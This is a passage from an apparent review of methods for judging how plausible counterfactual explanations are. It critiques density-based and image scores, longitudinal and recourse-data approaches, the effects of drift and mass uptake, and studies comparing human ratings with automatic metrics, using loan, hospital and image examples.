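The prototype method, alibi-Proto-CF, is the best of the five on IM1 and the worst on every other score. The same is true on CIFAR-10, although its lead on IM1 is small there (1.02, against 1.04 to 1.08 for the others). Van Looveren and Klaise introduced the method in the same paper as IM1 and IM2, yet a researcher would recommend it based on IM1 alone and reject it based on IM2 alone.

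Kareem and colleagues mark "implausibility" with an upward arrow, meaning that higher is better. This is probably right, because their score measures plausibility despite its name. The original formula, from Altmeyer and colleagues, averages the distance to real images of the target class, so lower is better. Kareem and colleagues replace the distance with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, so a high average means that the counterfactual resembles the target class. Some of their averages on CIFAR-10 are slightly negative, which is possible for structural similarity but not for a distance. Their printed formula for IM1 is wrong, because it uses the same autoencoder in the numerator and denominator. That ratio could never exceed 1, so their reported averages above 3 must come from the usual formula.

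With the directions settled, we can read the rank correlations between the scores.

| Scores compared | Sign if they agree | Digits (22,877 images) | CIFAR-10 (12,353 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 and "implausibility" | negative | 0.014 | −0.066 |
| Moran's I and "implausibility" | positive | 0.262 | 0.17 |

IM1 and "implausibility" are practically unrelated. Moran's I and "implausibility" agree weakly, putting a random pair of digits in the same order about 59% of the time by the same conversion as before. With samples this large, even a correlation of 0.014 is statistically significant (p = 0.037), so significance means little here. If both scores in a pair were as accurate as the forest density was on the invented populations, all these figures would be higher.

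Even the weak agreement between Moran's I and "implausibility" comes mostly from one generator. Kareem and colleagues found that the counterfactuals from alibi-Proto-CF form a separate cluster with poor values on both scores, and that the agreement doesn't extend to the other methods. Both scores can detect a generator that produces visibly broken images, but they are of little use for choosing between ordinary counterfactuals. On CIFAR-10, the average "implausibility" is also close to zero for all five generators, between −0.007 and 0.011, so there is very little difference to measure.

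Kareem and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different aspects of plausibility and that human validation may be essential. But low agreement could also mean that some scores are mostly noise, and we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

As in the experiments on counterfactual training, the averages leave out failed attempts. PIECE has the best or joint best "implausibility" and Moran's I on both datasets, but it reached the intended class in only 27% of its attempts on the digits. It turned 57% of 4s into 9s but only 9% of 7s into 6s. PIECE's averages therefore include a larger share of easy cases than those of C-Min-Edit, which succeeded 69% of the time.

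### Scores that change with the dataset

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* shows that a score can be reliable on one dataset and misleading on another. It compares IM1 with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators. FID passes the real images and the counterfactuals through a neural network and compares the averages and spreads of the network's internal values for the two groups. Lower is better for both scores. The paper's authors judged the invertible network's images to be the most realistic on both datasets.

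| Generator | IM1, digits | FID, digits | IM1, faces | FID, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.99 | 50 | 0.98 | 206 |
| Prototype method | 0.99 | 308 | 0.99 | 484 |
| Invertible network | 0.88 | 91 | 1.03 | 98 |

IM1 ranks the invertible network first for the digits and last for the faces. FID ranks the 2017 method first for the digits and the invertible network first for the faces. Someone who checked either score on only one of these datasets could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other dataset.

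The paper also scored the same digits twice, once with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and once with values from 0 to 1, after retraining the autoencoders for each range. The prototype method's IM2 rose from 0.53 to 1.94 (again multiplied by 100). Much of this follows from the formula, which divides by the sum of the absolute pixel values. Most of a digit image is black background, and each black pixel adds 0.5 to the sum in the first range and nothing in the second, so the sum shrinks to roughly a quarter. The methods ranked the same in both ranges, but comparing the prototype method's score in the first range with the invertible network's score in the second (1.47) would reverse their order. The paper notes that published IM2 scores from two groups using different ranges differ by about a factor of ten.

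Even two scores from the same paper can give conflicting results. In the counterfactual training experiments by Altmeyer and colleagues, the average distance to real digits fell, but the measure that compares whole groups of images got slightly, though not significantly, worse.

### Scoring generators on what they optimise

A generator that searches for high values of a score also finds records whose scores are too high. Suppose the candidates' true log-densities have a standard deviation of 1, the estimator's errors do too, and the generator picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates. That candidate will score about 4.6 above the average, but its true log-density will be only about 2.3 above average. A second estimator with unrelated errors would give roughly the true figure, but one with the same design and training data would probably share some of the first one's errors.

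This matters for the largest recent comparison, the July 2026 benchmark by Furman and colleagues. It measures plausibility by log-density under a masked autoregressive flow, a normalising flow that models each feature given the ones before it. One of the 14 generators it compares is PPCEF, by Wielopolski and colleagues, which uses a normalising flow to push counterfactuals towards dense regions. Two researchers worked on both papers, and the benchmark uses a masked autoregressive flow because of results in the PPCEF paper. Furman and colleagues describe fitting one density estimator for each split of the data and using this type of flow both for scoring and for generators that need a density, so they probably scored PPCEF with the same flow that had guided its search. The main text doesn't discuss the overlap.

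PPCEF and CCHVAE both had high log-densities in the main comparison, while DiCE had lower ones. CCHVAE's result is more informative than PPCEF's because CCHVAE uses a variational autoencoder and doesn't optimise the flow's log-density. The paper concludes that SACE, which builds its counterfactuals from real cases, has the strongest "manifold adherence", a property it elsewhere links to a low Local Outlier Factor (LOF). The best generator therefore seems to depend on whether plausibility is measured by the flow's log-density or by LOF.

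Among generators that explain decisions for whole groups, T-CREx produced more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE but had very low success rates, so its average may again reflect the easy cases. When the model predicted a number, the 2017 method averaged a log-density of 8.50. The benchmark scales every feature to between 0 and 1, which raises the density and makes log-densities above zero possible, so this figure can't be compared with results on another scale.

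The flow also learns its classes from the predictions of the model being explained. For a bank, its "approved" class would be everyone the model approves, including people who would default. If the model wrongly approves many applicants like case B, with a good income and no time in the job, the flow will treat B as a typical approved applicant.

Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, compare eight generators on 140 datasets and find that their own, DANCE, is significantly the most plausible. The score is the quantity that DANCE minimises:

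(1/|V|) · Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − vᵢ)², with vᵢ = Σₚ wₚᵢ x′ₚ

Here |V| is the number of features, and vᵢ is a linear model's prediction of feature i from its parents, the features with arrows pointing to it in a graph learned from the data. Real records deviate from these predictions, so a counterfactual that matches the predictions exactly scores better than most real records. As printed, the formula also compares any feature without parents to zero. For example, if two features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second is 0.6 times the first plus noise, real records score 0.82 on average, while a record with both features at zero gets a perfect score of 0. The significance test on 140 datasets shows that DANCE's lead is not due to chance, but not that the score measures realism.

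*FCx* (2026) uses LOF in both its search and its evaluation. It also describes computing LOF from the counterfactuals' distances to each other rather than their distances to real records. An evenly spread group of impossible counterfactuals would then score close to 1, the value for a normal point.

Optimising a score can still produce real improvements. Dandl and colleagues judged their generators by the true likelihood, which none of the generators had access to. On average, the two that used the forest density produced more plausible counterfactuals than the other three.

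When the true likelihood is unknown, researchers can at least repeat the scoring with other models. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does this for effectiveness, meaning whether a separate classifier detects the intended change in the X-ray. The paper re-scored every counterfactual with six publicly available evaluators of differing quality. The six resulting rankings of the generators agreed closely, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.949, so any two rankings put about 97% of pairs of generators in the same order on average. For plausibility, the equivalent would be to re-score every counterfactual with several density estimates that no generator had used in its search.

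## Using records of how people change over time

Scores based on density and distance ignore the applicant's starting point, so they can't show whether she could ever reach the altered record. Asemota and Hooker instead propose using longitudinal data, meaning repeated records of the same people, to score how closely the proposed change resembles changes that people have already gone through. Their score is a proxy for how plausible the change is.

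### A distance between changes

Suppose a lender has records of n people at two dates. Subtracting each person's earlier record from the later one gives n observed changes, D₁ to Dₙ. For an applicant x and a counterfactual x′, the longitudinal distance is

L(x, x′) = (1/s) · Σ ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖, over the s observed changes closest to x′ − x

The term x′ − x is the proposed change. A low distance means that at least s people have changed in much the same way.

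We can apply this to the loan example, leaving out age for now and measuring income in thousands. Three earlier applicants changed by (2, 1), (3, 1) and (6, −2), where the first number is the change in income and the second is the change in years in the job. The third applicant moved to a better-paid job and lost two years of tenure. The table uses the L1 distance.

| Case | Proposed change | Distance to (2, 1) | Distance to (3, 1) | Distance to (6, −2) | Score, s = 1 | Score, s = 2 |
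|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 1) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | (6, −2) | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |

With s = 1, B has a perfect score because someone in the records made exactly that change, even if few people in the bank's files have a good income and no time in the job. A combines the raise of the person who changed jobs with the extra year of the people who stayed, and nobody in the records got both. With s = 2, A and B both score 3, so the score no longer distinguishes a rare but real change from one that isn't in the records.

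Asemota and Hooker's *Using Longitudinal Data for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* averages over s observed changes so that a single rare history can't dominate the score. A larger s requires the proposed change to resemble more of the observed ones. How much this raises B's score depends on the number of precedents. If 1% of 10,000 people had made a move like B, there would be 100 precedents, and B's score would stay near zero even with s = 20.

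The features also need a common scale. Asemota and Hooker divide the difference in each feature by the spread of the observed changes in that feature, measured by either the median or the average absolute deviation. For features with several categories, they use the rate at which people change category. A given difference therefore counts as a larger change when the feature rarely changes.

The choice of divisor can determine the result. In the three records above, tenure changed by 1, 1 and −2. The median change is 1 and two of the three people match it, so the median absolute deviation is zero, even though the third person's tenure changed quite differently. In one experiment, Asemota and Hooker add 0.00001 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If the lender did this with the median version, B's score for s = 2 would jump from 3 to about 150,000. The average absolute deviation is 1.33,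 so it causes no such jump.

Age is an extreme case of the same problem. Everybody gets exactly one year older over a year, so the changes in age have no spread. Cases A, B and C keep the applicant at 33, a change of 0 where every real person changed by 1, so each would score at least 100,000. D makes her four years younger and would score at least 500,000. Rejecting D is correct, but the score rules out the other three only because the generator left her age unchanged. Dropping age permanently doesn't solve this, because D would then be a recommendation to change nothing. The lender would have to add the elapsed time to her age before scoring.

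The formula also doesn't account for where a change starts. An applicant with one year in the job who made the same change as B would end up with −1 years, and with s = 1 the score would still be perfect. Asemota and Hooker leave accounting for the person's current features to future work.

### Four hours in a hospital

Asemota and Hooker tried the score on MIMIC-III, a large set of hospital records. They trained a model on 1,350 features recorded at admission to predict whether a patient would suffer acute respiratory failure within four hours. For each of 229 test patients classified as at risk, they requested ten altered records that the model would classify as safe from DiCE, a generator that returns several different counterfactuals at once. The observed changes were the differences between measurements at admission and four hours later.

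They ran the experiment twice, once letting DiCE change any feature and once letting it change only the 20 features derived from vital signs.

| | All features free | Only vital signs free |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who got counterfactuals | 229 | 120 |
| Features changed, on average | 30 | 5 |
| Counterfactuals scoring above 100,000 | 74% | 0% |
| Patients with at least one plausible counterfactual | under a third | all 120 |

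100,000 is 1 divided by the added constant of 0.00001, so it has no medical meaning. A score above it means that the counterfactual changed something that hadn't changed for any patient in the records. About half of the counterfactuals in the unrestricted run altered a feature that Asemota and Hooker consider immutable, such as religion or hospital ward. But patients move between wards, and many features that stay the same for four hours can change within a week. The 74% therefore applies to a four-hour window, and longer records might have given a lower figure.

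The cut-off for "plausible" was generous. Asemota and Hooker set it at the score for changing one feature that had changed for only one patient. With 10,000 patients and a yes-or-no feature, the cut-off would be about 5,000. Changing thirty features that each change in one patient in ten would add at most about 170 to the score, even if all thirty had never changed together in any patient. The figure of "under a third" could therefore be an overestimate.

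Restricting the search to vital signs made every counterfactual plausible, as expected, because pulse and breathing vary in most patients over four hours. But it left 109 patients without a counterfactual. DiCE may have missed some that existed, but the restriction also blocked changes to other features the model relied on.

### Simulated careers

In the second experiment, Asemota and Hooker used the score during the search as well as afterwards. They used Adult-Income, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than a given amount. It has only one record per person, so they simulated a second. In the simulation, some people swapped occupation, working hours and capital gains or losses with someone of the same education level, and some gained more education before swapping. Everyone aged by one to ten years. Race, nationality and marital status stayed the same.

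They then ran a genetic algorithm, which starts with random candidates, keeps the better half and mixes their features to produce new candidates. The default version selected for counterfactuals that were close to the original and changed few features. The longitudinal version selected for counterfactuals that were close to the original and had a low longitudinal distance. They generated ten counterfactuals for each person.

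| | Default, 30,000 | Longitudinal, 30,000 | Default, 50,000 | Longitudinal, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average validity | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| People with no valid counterfactual | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| People with ten valid counterfactuals | 75% | 65% | 72% | 31% |
| Counterfactuals that changed an immutable feature | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The fall from 84% to 0% follows from how the records were simulated. Nobody in them changed race, nationality or marital status, so the score penalised every such change heavily. A simple rule against changing these features would have achieved the same result without longitudinal data. Real records would have contained marriages and divorces, so some changes to features that Asemota and Hooker count as immutable would have had precedents.

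The loss of validity is more informative. It was small at the 30,000 threshold, which 44% of people exceed, and large at 50,000, which 24% exceed. One of the people below 50,000 was a 33-year-old black woman who had never married and worked as an executive for the federal government. The default search either made her white and a "husband" while leaving her gender female, or gave her a husband and Scottish nationality. The longitudinal search changed her job to one in transport, but the model still predicted an income below 50,000.

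Unlike the longitudinal counterfactuals, the default ones at least show, as in the law-school experiment, that personal characteristics such as race can change the prediction. Asemota and Hooker warn that a model that relies on such a characteristic, directly or indirectly, may leave a whole class of people without any plausible counterfactual.

Even in its own simulation, the longitudinal search didn't always stay within the observed changes. One of its top suggestions for a 37-year-old man was an associate degree at 53, 16 years later, although nobody in the simulation aged by more than ten years. The score penalizes unprecedented changes, but the search can still return one if the rest of the counterfactual fits well.

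### How close this comes to ground truth

Asemota and Hooker describe longitudinal data as "something close to the 'ground truth' of plausibility". This is a fair description for changes that did happen. If reliable records show that someone in the applicant's position changed jobs and went from 30,000 to 36,000, then the change is possible for someone in that position, which a density score can't establish.

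It is less clear what the applicant should do with this information. Asemota and Hooker acknowledge that the records don't show which changes people made on purpose. Someone's savings may have grown because they inherited money from a parent, and a bank shouldn't recommend a change just because it has happened before.

Other changes are deliberate but indirect. A patient can't decide to have a slower pulse, and a doctor who lowers it with a drug may leave the failing lungs as they were. Cheng et al. (2026) make a similar criticism of standard counterfactual methods, which assume that the features in a patient's history are independent and can all change at once. In their example, a patient is told that their predicted risk would have been 41% instead of 73% if their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, had been 6.5% instead of 8.2%. Many patients have had such a drop, so it would score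 well on longitudinal distance, but the patient would still have to find out which diet or medication would produce it.

Advice can also alter how people change. In the past, most people who left a job may have had a better offer in hand. Someone who leaves because of a letter from the bank may not have one, and the old records would then make leaving look safer than it is. Asemota and Hooker mention this risk too.

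Finally, the records leave out changes that nobody has made yet. A new training scheme has no graduates, so the changes it makes possible get low plausibility scores. A bank also has a second record only for customers who came back. If people whose finances got worse tend to stay away, the records will make improvement look more common than it is.

### Newer methods and tests

Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, address the missing starting point. They use people's histories to estimate p(x′ | x), the probability that someone in state x will next be in state x′, and define the cost of a change as

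cost(x′ | x) ∝ −log p(x′ | x)

The method then looks for the most probable next state that the model would approve. Suppose that 200 past applicants had records like our applicant's, and that a year later 60 of them had made a change like C and 4 a change like B. Taking the negative natural logarithm of each proportion gives C a score of 1.2 and B a score of 3.9. B is less probable but still clearly possible, and the lender doesn't have to choose s. A model of this kind can also learn that a 33-year-old will be 34 next year and that nobody has −1 years in a job.

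The formula's weakness is that it assumes whatever people usually do is easy. In one of Madaan and Bedathur's sample histories, a student's bank balance falls from −57,000 at the age of 18 to −174,000 at 20. If most students follow that path, the formula treats going deeper into debt as an easy change. An easy step may also be rare because few people know it would help, and advice is most useful in those cases.

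Madaan and Bedathur report lower costs and higher success rates than earlier approaches. But two of their three datasets are entirely synthetic, and the third extends the Adult data with invented changes over time. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover rules researchers wrote into a simulation, but not how well it would learn from the messier histories of real borrowers.

Medicine has more real histories to work with. *GlyTwin* (2025) recommends behaviour changes to people with type 1 diabetes and checks its counterfactuals in two ways that don't rely on the classifier it explains. It scored 0.873 on a nearest-neighbour test against historical data, at least 3.5% better than the strongest competitor, and an external simulator confirmed about 86% of its counterfactuals. Both checks are better evidence than the classifier's own predictions, but neither tracks what happens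 to patients who follow the advice.

*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) compares counterfactual with generic advice for 2,613 people who had worn a tracking device for at least three weeks. Judges preferred the counterfactual advice in 98.2% of blinded votes and rated its predicted health impact at 4.94 out of 5, against 4.17 for the generic advice. These judgments don't show whether anyone slept longer or walked more because of the advice.

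### Recourse data

None of these records link a piece of advice to what happened to the person who acted on it. Plečko and colleagues define *recourse data* as pairs of records that supply this link, with each pair describing one refused person before and after carrying out a known action. A bank could collect such data by recording which advice it sent, who acted on it, and what their next application contained.

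As in the exam example, a person's hidden traits have a fixed part (ability) and circumstances that can change (stress and sleep). Plečko and colleagues ask when a lender can predict the effect of an action from ordinary records alone. Their condition, post-recourse stability, has two parts:

- For features that the action doesn't affect, the hidden traits stay the same.
- For features that it does affect, the fixed part stays the same, and the circumstances follow the same distribution as before.

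The second part fails if people do better on a test because they have taken it before. It also fails in the exam example if students are typically more stressed and sleep less before a resit. If all of them went to office hours, we would predict an average score of 1 from ordinary records, but the true average at the resit would be −1.

When stability holds, ordinary records show how a feature will be distributed after the action, given the features that cause it, but not where in that distribution a particular person will end up. Plečko and colleagues therefore look at the person's rank among people with the same values for those causes, and link the ranks before and after the action with a formula called Frank's copula, which has one setting, τ. At τ = 1 everyone keeps their rank, and at τ = 0 the new rank doesn't depend on the old one. At τ = 2/3, five out of six pairs of people stay in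 the same order.

They propose a different procedure for each amount of recourse data:

1. With none, the lender tries several values of τ and sees how much the predicted success of the advice depends on them.
2. With a small amount, the lender estimates τ and tests whether Frank's copula fits.
3. With a large amount, the lender drops both the copula and the stability condition. It predicts each later value directly from the person's earlier value and from the old and new values of its causes.

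For real data, their experiments use the HELOC records of 10,459 applicants. These contain no follow-up, so only the first procedure can use them as they are. Plečko and colleagues picked refused applicants who had paid on time on fewer than 70% of their credit accounts and whose balances exceeded 50% of their credit limits. The simulated action raised the share of accounts paid on time to 85% and cut balances to 20% of the limits. As expected, the predicted outcomes were more spread out for lower values of τ, but nothing in the data shows which value is right.

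The procedure also assumes that the person carries out the action, which would be hard in this case. Someone who has paid on time on 13 of 20 accounts would need 27 new accounts without a late payment to reach 85%, unless old accounts drop off the file. Records of real borrowers over time would show whether anyone manages this.

For the other two procedures, Plečko and colleagues fitted equations to part of the HELOC data and simulated people before and after an action. They ran the second procedure's test 100 times, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs. When the simulation followed Frank's copula, the test raised few false alarms. When they changed the simulation so that a person's rank could only rise, the test detected the problem, with most p-values close to zero. The test can't identify the cause of a problem, which might be the wrong copula, a lack of stability or a mistake in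 the causal graph.

In that second simulation, the third procedure came closest to the true outcomes for 50 test applicants. Ignoring the earlier record gave worse predictions, and relying on Frank's copula gave the worst. Plečko and colleagues also prove that, for linear equations and large samples, using the earlier record reduces the variance of the prediction error by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the hidden influences before and after. In the exam example ρ is 2/3, so the variance falls by 44%.

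These results show that the statistics would work if a lender had the data. Real recourse data would be further complicated because they cover only people whom the lender refused and who then acted. Plečko and colleagues can correct for this if the decision to act depends only on recorded features and everyone has some chance of acting, but they do not address cases where the decision depends on hidden traits. For example, determined applicants may be more likely both to follow the advice and to get the loan without it, which would make the advice look better than it is. A lender could limit this bias by sending advice to a random half of refused applicants and comparing the two halves, although that would measure only the average effect of sending the advice.

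### Advice that expires

Records of past changes also go out of date. If wages and prices both rose by 10% while a lender collected its data, the files will contain many raises from 30,000 to 33,000 that left people no better off. Case C will look easy to achieve, but a raise of that size may be much less common once inflation slows.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study advice that takes time to carry out. They prove that advice based on the average for similar people stays optimal if the model is fixed and the statistical behaviour of the features doesn't change over time, but it may not if there is a trend. Advice tailored to one individual fares worse, since it can be optimal only if nothing random happens between the advice and the next application.

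Asking for a larger change than necessary only postpones the problem. Suppose our applicant needs 2,000 more in savings to be approved today, and rising rents cost her 1,000 a year. If she adds 2,000, she will be 1,000 short after a year, while adding 5,000 gives her three years before she falls short. Calculating new advice when she reapplies doesn't help much either, because the new advice will also take time to follow.

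De Toni and colleagues tested this by adding trends and seasonal swings to existing datasets. They estimated the causal equations from the first 50 time steps and measured how often the recommended actions would lead to approval at later steps. The table shows the results for a loan dataset. The first three methods include a small safety margin, and the fourth forecasts how the applicant's features will change.

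| Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual counterfactual | 86% | 39% | 7% |
| Average over similar people | 92% | 54% | 15% |
| No causal links between features | 92% | 46% | 13% |
| Average over similar people, with forecast | 82% | 89% | 72% |

Making the margin ten times as large raised the first three figures at step 100 to only 24%, 39% and 17%. Forecasting helped a lot here, although its results varied widely between runs. It had no advantage on the Adult data, where the plain average over similar people still worked 97% of the time at step 100. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, forecasting did worse than the plain average by step 100 (78% against 87%) because it had underestimated the trend.

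Because De Toni and colleagues chose the trends themselves, the table shows that drift can make advice stop working, but not how quickly this happens at a real bank. They say that suitable real datasets are unavailable or very hard to get. Banks have records of people who reapply, but rarely share them. EU law already gives vetted researchers access to data from large online platforms, and De Toni and colleagues suggest extending this kind of access to other fields.

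### Many people acting at once

A change that is plausible for each applicant can be impossible for all of them to make at once. If 50 of a bank's refused applicants win a promotion in a normal year, C has plenty of precedents. But if the bank then advises 5,000 people to seek promotion, their employers won't create 5,000 new posts for them.

Even when everyone succeeds in making the changes their counterfactuals describe, retraining on the new data can change the model. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues simulated this in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), using artificial data and three real datasets, two of them about credit. In each of 50 rounds, a random 5% of the unfavourable class adopted their counterfactuals exactly, and the researchers then retrained the model on the altered data. At that rate, about 92% of the class moves by the end.

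The models got worse at classifying people outside the experiment. The average F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell on all three real datasets, and by more than 10 percentage points on the credit-card default data. On artificial data with overlapping classes, the final model classified up to nearly 25% of individuals differently from the original model. This happens because many counterfactuals lie just past the decision boundary. Once these people count as good borrowers in the training data, retraining moves the boundary towards people who used to be refused. Later applicants then need smaller changes to get a loan, and the bank lends to people who are more likely to default.

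Altmeyer and colleagues expected realistic counterfactuals to cause less disruption. On artificial data, generators that search a learned representation of the data changed the model least. On the real datasets, they didn't reduce the changes to the model, and they shifted the data far more than the other generators did, perhaps because the real data were harder to represent. Requiring counterfactuals to go further into the target class helped on artificial data, but less clearly on real data. It also means more effort for each applicant.

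The simulation assumes that everybody follows the advice and that the bank then counts them all as good borrowers. A real bank would eventually see who repays, and the boundary could then move the other way. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* proves that the retraining caused by advice may make that advice invalid if the recommended actions change, or depend on, features that don't cause the outcome. Applicants who followed the advice could then be refused again.

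De Toni and colleagues give the number of books in an applicant's home as an example of such a feature. A university might use it to predict academic success, but an applicant could buy 1,000 books without reading any. If thousands of applicants did this, the number of books would no longer predict much, and a retrained model would give it little weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* therefore recommends advising people to change only features that cause the outcome. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also studies how recourse and retraining affect each other in a causal setting.

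Mass uptake does less harm when people really improve. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that influence the data they predict, points out that someone who changes jobs and earns more may be better able to repay. If the link between features and repayment stays the same, the classifier loses no accuracy. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models a population in which institutions choose how strict to be and applicants choose whether to improve. Offering recourse could lead all unqualified applicants to improve, but qualified applicants still had to spend effort meeting the stricter institutions' demands.

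## Human ratings and human-made counterfactuals

Researchers can ask people instead of computing a score or consulting records of change. They can have judges rate counterfactuals, or have people make their own and compare these with generated ones.

### How rarely researchers ask

A 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues covered 117 papers, including 100 that proposed a method. Of the 117, 36 (31%) included some kind of user study. In 25 papers, people tested the method the paper proposed, and only 7 papers compared one method with another. Many of the other studies compared showing people counterfactuals with showing them no explanation, which can't show which method's counterfactuals are more believable.

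The survey and later papers report these counts inconsistently. The survey's summary gives the share of methods tested by users as 21%, but 25 out of 100 is 25%. The 21% probably comes from dividing 25 by all 117 papers. Delaney and colleagues give the 31% as 36 out of 127, which is 28%. These discrepancies don't affect the seven comparisons, which matter most for plausibility.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* that experiments comparing subtypes of explanation are still largely nonexistent.

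Researchers at the University of Ulm ran some of the few early comparisons. According to Delaney and colleagues, Förster and colleagues asked people to rate how typical, realistic and suitable counterfactuals were, and the Ulm method scored higher than the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues on all three. Keane and colleagues report that people in the Ulm studies much preferred counterfactuals with two or three changes to those with only one. Ratings can therefore distinguish between generators, at least when the question is specific and the generators differ a lot.

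### Ratings compared with scores

In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit model. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) They rated whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely not). About 35% found explanations with one feature detailed enough, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three.

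In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), the same group later put the same five questions to 167 people and compared the answers with seven automatic metrics. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals from three datasets: MUS and HRT, with two classes each, and OBE, with seven. Four of the metrics were sparsity, proximity, closeness (the average distance to the five nearest training records) and a version of the Oracle score that combines the confidence of two classifiers. The other three were the trust score (how much closer a counterfactual lies to its predicted class than to any other class), diversity (how unrelated the changed features are to each other) and completeness (how far the changes cover the features that matter most to the model).

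Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with a combined score for overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It accounts for about 9% of the variation in that score. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value, including those for closeness and the Oracle score, the two metrics that come nearest to measuring plausibility as data.

The separate datasets gave contradictory results.

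| Dataset | Metrics with notable correlations | Ratings involved | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUS | sparsity, diversity, proximity, closeness | detail, satisfaction, overall quality | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| OBE | diversity, trust score, completeness | several, including plausibility and satisfaction | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| HRT | none | none | weak, mixed signs |

The correlation for diversity is negative on MUS and positive on OBE. Pooling the datasets can cancel out such opposite relationships, so a near-zero correlation across all 85 cases doesn't mean that a metric is irrelevant in every dataset. But a rule such as "more diverse is better" doesn't transfer from one dataset to another.

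Overall quality also depends on things like clarity, so the answers to the plausibility question are worth examining separately. The study links plausibility ratings to metrics only on OBE, where the metrics are diversity, the trust score and completeness. On HRT, no metric correlated significantly with plausibility or any other rating. On MUS, the study highlights correlations with detail, satisfaction and overall quality. It does not link closeness or the Oracle score to plausibility ratings on any dataset.

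Combining metrics did not help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of predictive model, and tested the predictions on counterfactuals not used in training. Linear regression had an average R² of −1.25, where 0 is the result of always guessing the average rating and 1 is perfect. Random forests did best, but still averaged −0.47. The study presents one example in detail, in which random forests predicted satisfaction on HRT. The best combination in that example used three metrics and reached 0.33, which overstates how well the metrics predict ratings because it is the highest of 127 attempts.

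These results are weaker evidence against the metrics than they look. Each dataset supplied about 28 counterfactuals, enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.5 or more. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of 28 would miss it about two times out of three. The predictive models each learned from only about 22 cases, and with so few, a model that uses seven metrics can easily fit noise.

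All 85 counterfactuals also came from a single generator that favours realistic cases. If raters see few unrealistic counterfactuals, their ratings can't show how much realism matters to them. If realism correlated with ratings at 0.5 across all kinds of counterfactuals, but this generator's output varied only half as much in realism, the correlation within that output would be about 0.28. A fairer test would add output from a generator that ignores realism, such as the 2017 method.

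### Which way the scale runs

On the original scale, 1 means "definitely yes", so a lower number is a better rating. The 2026 study interprets the negative correlations on MUS as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is right only if the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis. If they used the raw answers, every conclusion about direction is backwards. Raters on MUS would have preferred more and larger changes, and a high trust score would have gone with worse ratings.

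The results give some support to both readings of the rating scale. If the scale is reversed, the MUS raters found explanations less sufficiently detailed when more features changed, which is odd and contradicts what Liedeker and colleagues found in 2024. But if the raw scale is right, the MUS raters preferred counterfactuals far from any real record, and the OBE raters disliked explanations that cover the model's most important features. The study's own interpretation produces fewer surprising results, so it is probably correct. Either way, the correlations are equally weak and change sign between datasets.

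### What a plausibility rating measures

Individual raters in the 2026 study agreed little with each other. Averaging their ratings reduces the noise, but with few raters, the remaining noise still limits how well any metric can correlate with the average. For example, if the answers of two random raters correlate at 0.2, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.56. Even a perfect metric could correlate with that average at no more than 0.75, the square root of the reliability. With twenty raters, the limit rises to 0.91.

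Adding more raters doesn't help if they really disagree. If half of a panel finds case B believable and the other half doesn't, the average rating will be near the middle of the scale, which doesn't match any rater's opinion.

Ratings on the five questions were also strongly correlated. A single component, meaning one weighted combination of the five ratings, explained 74.1% of their variance. This would correspond to a correlation of about 0.68 between each pair of questions if all pairs were equally correlated. People who call a counterfactual plausible may therefore mostly be saying that they approve of it. Or this generator's realistic counterfactuals may really have tended to be clear and satisfying too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need counterfactuals that are good in one respect and bad in another.

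The question's wording adds to the problem. Participants in 2024 answered "Is the provided explanation plausible?", which is about the explanation rather than whether the altered person is believable. Someone who reads that our applicant would have got the loan at 29 could answer yes because banks plausibly consider age, while someone else could answer no because she can't become younger. Both answers would be reasonable, but they would put judgments about different things on the same scale.

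### Ratings of deliberately flawed counterfactuals

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues built CounterEval, a dataset that comes closer to what is needed. They based its 30 scenarios on the output of real generators and partly rewrote them to make some good and others bad in particular respects. In some, a person would have to change their age or lower their level of education. Others changed related features, such as hours studied and average grade, in conflicting directions. Each of 206 people rated every scenario on eight scales, taking 42 minutes on average.

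None of the scales has the name "plausibility", but three of them come close to parts of it.

| Scale | What raters judged |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | whether the suggested actions are practical and realistic |
| Consistency | whether the parts of the explanation fit together without contradiction |
| Trust | whether the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome |

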